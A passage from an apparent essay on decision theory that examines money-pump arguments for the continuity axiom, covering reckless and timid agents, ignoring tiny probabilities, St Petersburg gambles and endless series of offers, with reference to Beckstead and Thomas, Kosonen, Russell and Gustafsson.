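An expected utility maximiser may also pay for tiny chances. Suppose each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility and utility has no upper limit. The agent will pay $1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize worth more than a billion units, but for a one-in-a-trillion chance, the prize must be worth more than a trillion. For any fixed prize, the agent refuses once the chance is small enough, so continuity holds.

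Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call an agent reckless if, for any sure finite payoff and any positive probability, the agent would rather have that probability of some larger finite payoff. A reckless agent needs a larger payoff as the probability shrinks. An agent is infinity-obsessed if they prefer any positive probability of an infinite payoff to any sure finite one. An agent who maximises expected value is reckless if and only if the value of finite payoffs has no upper bound.

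An exploiter who can enlarge the prize can therefore take a dollar from the reckless agent with as little risk of having to pay out as they like. The losses can also be terrible. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal the same bet every fifty years. Satan will toss a biased coin, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer until his next visit. The chance of a single head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, but the prize for heads is a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal accepts because he maximises expected utility and puts no upper bound on utility. When Satan finds that the chance is really far smaller, he promises more planets, and Pascal thinks the new offer is even better.

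As worded, limit unexploitability allows the improbable prize to change as its chance shrinks. If the prize can grow, the principle rules out some agents who satisfy all four axioms, so it cannot be used to argue that those axioms are what rationality requires. If the prize is fixed, the principle rules out only the optimist. But the reckless agent is just as likely to lose the dollar, so the optimist's fault is indifference to how small the chance of the prize is. Someone not already attracted to continuity has little reason to accept this version of the principle.

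The difference between the two agents also disappears if infinite payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of some huge finite prize to a given sure thing. The same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good, so by transitivity it is better than the sure thing. This holds for every positive chance and every finite sure thing, so the reckless agent is infinity-obsessed and violates continuity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine people who are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If these people were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend almost all their resources looking for an infinite payoff instead of building a finite utopia.

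### The cost of refusing tiny chances

Avoiding recklessness has a serious drawback. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone with transitive preferences who isn't reckless must be timid, which means sometimes refusing to accept a slightly lower chance of a prize for any increase in the prize, however large. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each ticket seems better than the one before, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 per cent. But after 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10^50,000 years and will almost certainly die that night, which seems much worse than keeping the first ticket.

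For an expected utility maximiser, timidity means that utility has an upper bound. This is compatible with all four axioms, but it has strange results. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is very close to the bound. One gamble gives 10¹⁰ happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second gamble gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent may prefer the first gamble, because the extra second of misery matters more to them than the extra happy years.

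Bounding utility also doesn't rule out every preference for long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the upper bound, and helping everyone alive adds almost no utility. Someone with bounded utility may therefore prefer helping a few people if the conspiracy theory is true to helping everyone alive if it is false.

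This example also shows how a bounded value can make present choices depend on events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas use this dependence to argue against timidity. If we can create many more happy lives with a much greater probability, the number of lives in a distant galaxy should not matter.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principle behind this argument cannot be true if all that matters is the number of happy lives. The principle, which he calls separability, is that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes their ranking. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and let w be 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. They also toss a bonus coin. Three lotteries produce these numbers of lives:

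| Lottery | Bonus coin heads | Bonus coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

W has a 1/2 chance of giving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each give 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so W is better than either by stochastic dominance. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But both combinations give a total of 2w lives however the coins land, where w is the number of lives W gives.

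If separability applies only to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, it is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports recklessness. Russell suspects that any reason we have to accept this restricted principle is also a reason to accept the general one. The W example uses no upper bound, so dependence on distant events is a problem for reckless agents as well as for agents with bounded utility.

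Another way to avoid recklessness is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but Kosonen shows that this violates continuity. Suppose an agent ignores every chance below one in a million, and prefers a ticket with exactly that chance of a vast prize to a modest sure gain. Any risk of not getting the ticket, however small, puts the overall chance of the prize below the threshold, so the agent then prefers the sure gain. Like Gustafsson's pessimist, they would therefore pay a fixed amount to raise their probability of getting the ticket from 99.9999 per cent to 100 per cent.

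Ignoring chances of exactly one in a million as well doesn't help much. An agent who does this can satisfy the Archimedean form of continuity, although they violate the closed-set form. But for any risk of losing the ticket, the exploiter can choose a ticket whose chance is so close to the threshold that the risk brings it down to the threshold or below. The agent again pays a fixed amount to remove the risk. So satisfying the Archimedean axiom doesn't prevent nearly certain losses of this kind.

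Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence, and this leads to a sure loss. Suppose the agent will get $10 if a coin lands heads. After heads, they could swap the $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of the vast prize, and they would. Before the toss, the same plan offers only one chance in two million, which they treat as zero. So they pay $1 in advance to prevent the swap, although they could have kept the original coin toss for free. Kosonen finds no plausible way for them to avoid this pump and thinks it greatly weakens the case for ignoring small probabilities. The survival-first agent satisfies independence and so doesn't have this problem.

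### Infinitely many possible outcomes

The second step of the immunity proof replaces the branches of a chance event one at a time. If the event has infinitely many branches, this process never ends, and the conclusion can be false.

In the modern version of the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is worth 2 units of utility if this takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. An expected utility maximiser whose utility has no upper bound prefers the gamble to any finite prize, including every prize it could give. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such an agent would trade whatever they won for a second gamble of the same kind.

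An exploiter can use this to make them pay. Suppose the agent has one St Petersburg gamble and knows that they will receive two offers:

1. Before the coin tosses, they may pay 1 unit to make the exploiter leave.
2. If they have not paid, then after seeing their prize, they may give it up, with 2 more units, for a new St Petersburg gamble.

They would accept the second offer whatever they had won, because the new gamble is better than any finite prize even after the charge. So they end up with a St Petersburg gamble minus 2 units if they refuse to pay, and minus only 1 unit if they pay. By stochastic dominance, they prefer to pay. But they could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing both offers.

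This agent satisfies all four axioms on prospects with finitely many outcomes, but violates continuity once we include the St Petersburg gamble, because they prefer any chance of it to any finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965. They also show that the underlying problem does not depend on expected utility theory. If a reckless agent has transitive preferences and ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever the first is certain to turn out at least as well, they must prefer some gamble to each of its possible outcomes. Gustafsson's arguments do not cover such gambles, because he considers only prospects with finitely many outcomes.

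The survival-first agent can still be immune when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose they can never get more than 100 candy bars, so that their expected number of bars is always finite. If their plan is at least as good as a rival plan on every branch, it gives them at least as high a chance of survival overall. If the two plans give the same overall chance, they must also give the same chance on every branch with positive probability. The agent's plan then gives at least as many expected bars on each of those branches, and so at least as many overall. The second step of the proof therefore holds for this agent with infinitely many branches. The St Petersburg pump works because utility has no upper bound, which a lexicographic ranking does not require.

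### Endless series of offers

The immunity proof also has to start from a last choice, so it does not cover Gustafsson's infinite money pump, an endless series of improving offers that costs an agent money if they accept every one. Backward induction shows that the agent is not required to accept them all, but it does not settle what they should do instead.

Gustafsson points out that the agent cannot just adopt a rule of ending every such series of offers at the first opportunity. Suppose the agent holds A, the exploiter begins by asking for $1 to go away, and accepting all the later offers would cost $2. An agent with that rule pays the $1, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing both that offer and the next one.

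He sketches a different answer, in which the agent should consider the possible reasons for a choice, discard any that would no longer convince them at a later point where acting on it would lead them, and then act on whichever remaining reason leads to the best prospect. The wish not to pay for what they could have for free is a reason to walk away with A, and it passes this test. A plan to stop after exactly a googolplex of offers fails, because when the agent got there, they would see nothing special about that number and would prefer to continue.

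Gustafsson thinks randomising might work better. If the agent refuses each offer with a probability of, say, one in 1,000, they are certain to stop eventually and will probably have gained something. But when the random result is to stop, they may be tempted to randomise again.

An agent who ends up with A avoids paying but misses an easy gain, which Gustafsson does not count as exploitation. The same difficulty arises for anyone who always prefers more money, even if their utility is bounded, because an endless series of improvements has no best place to stop. The difficulty therefore has little to do with continuity.
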